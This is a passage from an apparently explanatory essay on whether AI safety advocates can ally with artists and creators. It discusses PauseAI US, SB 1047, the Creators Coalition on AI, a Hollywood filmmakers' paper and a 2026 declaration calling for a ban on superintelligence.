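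Other activists see more promise in a coalition. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners can differ on almost everything else because they share the goal of limiting warming. She wondered whether AI's critics could ever agree on a common goal. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI, so artists could join for their own reasons, provided they accept the group's proposed solutions. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests opposing the concentration of power, which already worries people in unions and churches. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, expected an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem.

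A forum post, *In my experience, the vast majority of people in AI safety are …*, claims that most people in AI safety favour such protests in theory. One commenter found talk of present harms mostly a distraction from explaining the alignment problem, but would have felt differently if there were already a policy that would substantially help and only needed a bigger coalition to pass. SB 1047 came close to being such a policy, which may be why it brought the two groups together when a general appeal for solidarity had not.

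### The creators' new groups

Creators also organised again in December 2025, forming the Creators Coalition on AI, and several of the people involved already had ties to AI safety. downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* lists Gordon-Levitt, the filmmaker Daniel Kwan and the writer David Goyer among the coalition's founders. Gordon-Levitt had campaigned for SB 1047 and in October 2025 signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Kwan produced a documentary about whether AI will destroy humanity.

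The coalition demands transparency, consent and payment for the use of creators' work as data, along with job protection, guardrails against deepfakes and a place for humans in creative work. These demands are close to those Ortiz took to the Senate, but they now have far more famous supporters. The coalition's founders acknowledge AI's business potential and don't call for a halt. They also haven't made extinction one of its main subjects, so the coalition overlaps with AI safety more in its people than in its programme. Still, a safety advocate looking for allies who want consent for training data would find one much more easily than Ellen did.

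Another Hollywood group has taken a different approach. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute began holding private meetings of filmmakers and technologists in November 2023. In 2026 they published a paper, which The Ankler's *First Look* reproduces. It distinguishes between routine tools such as noise removal, "human generative workflows" in which artists closely control a generator, and pictures made by prompting alone. It expressly leaves training data, licensing and consent for another discussion.

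The paper's main example is an animated short whose makers fine-tuned small models on their own paintings. Fine-tuning usually starts with a model that somebody has already trained, so the question of whose pictures went into that model remains. The filmmakers in this group want to keep using generators under their own control. A law that made generators scarce or expensive would hurt them, and safety advocates can't assume that everybody in Hollywood opposes AI.

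The broadest attempt so far to bring the groups together is about superintelligence. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans, and in March they and others released a joint declaration. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) reports that the declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and that its signers include SAG-AFTRA, America's largest federation of unions and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By signing, the actors' union went from supporting safety plans for large models to opposing a whole kind of AI.

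*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by warning of a "race to replace" and lists "creators" first among the people AI would replace. Artists and safety advocates can share the worry about replacement more easily than a copyright claim. A generator trained only on licensed pictures could still take an illustrator's commissions, so she might support limits on AI even after winning the right to refuse the use of her work in training. But safety advocates have less reason to campaign for that right if they can use the shared worry to ask artists directly to support a ban on superintelligence, as they now can.
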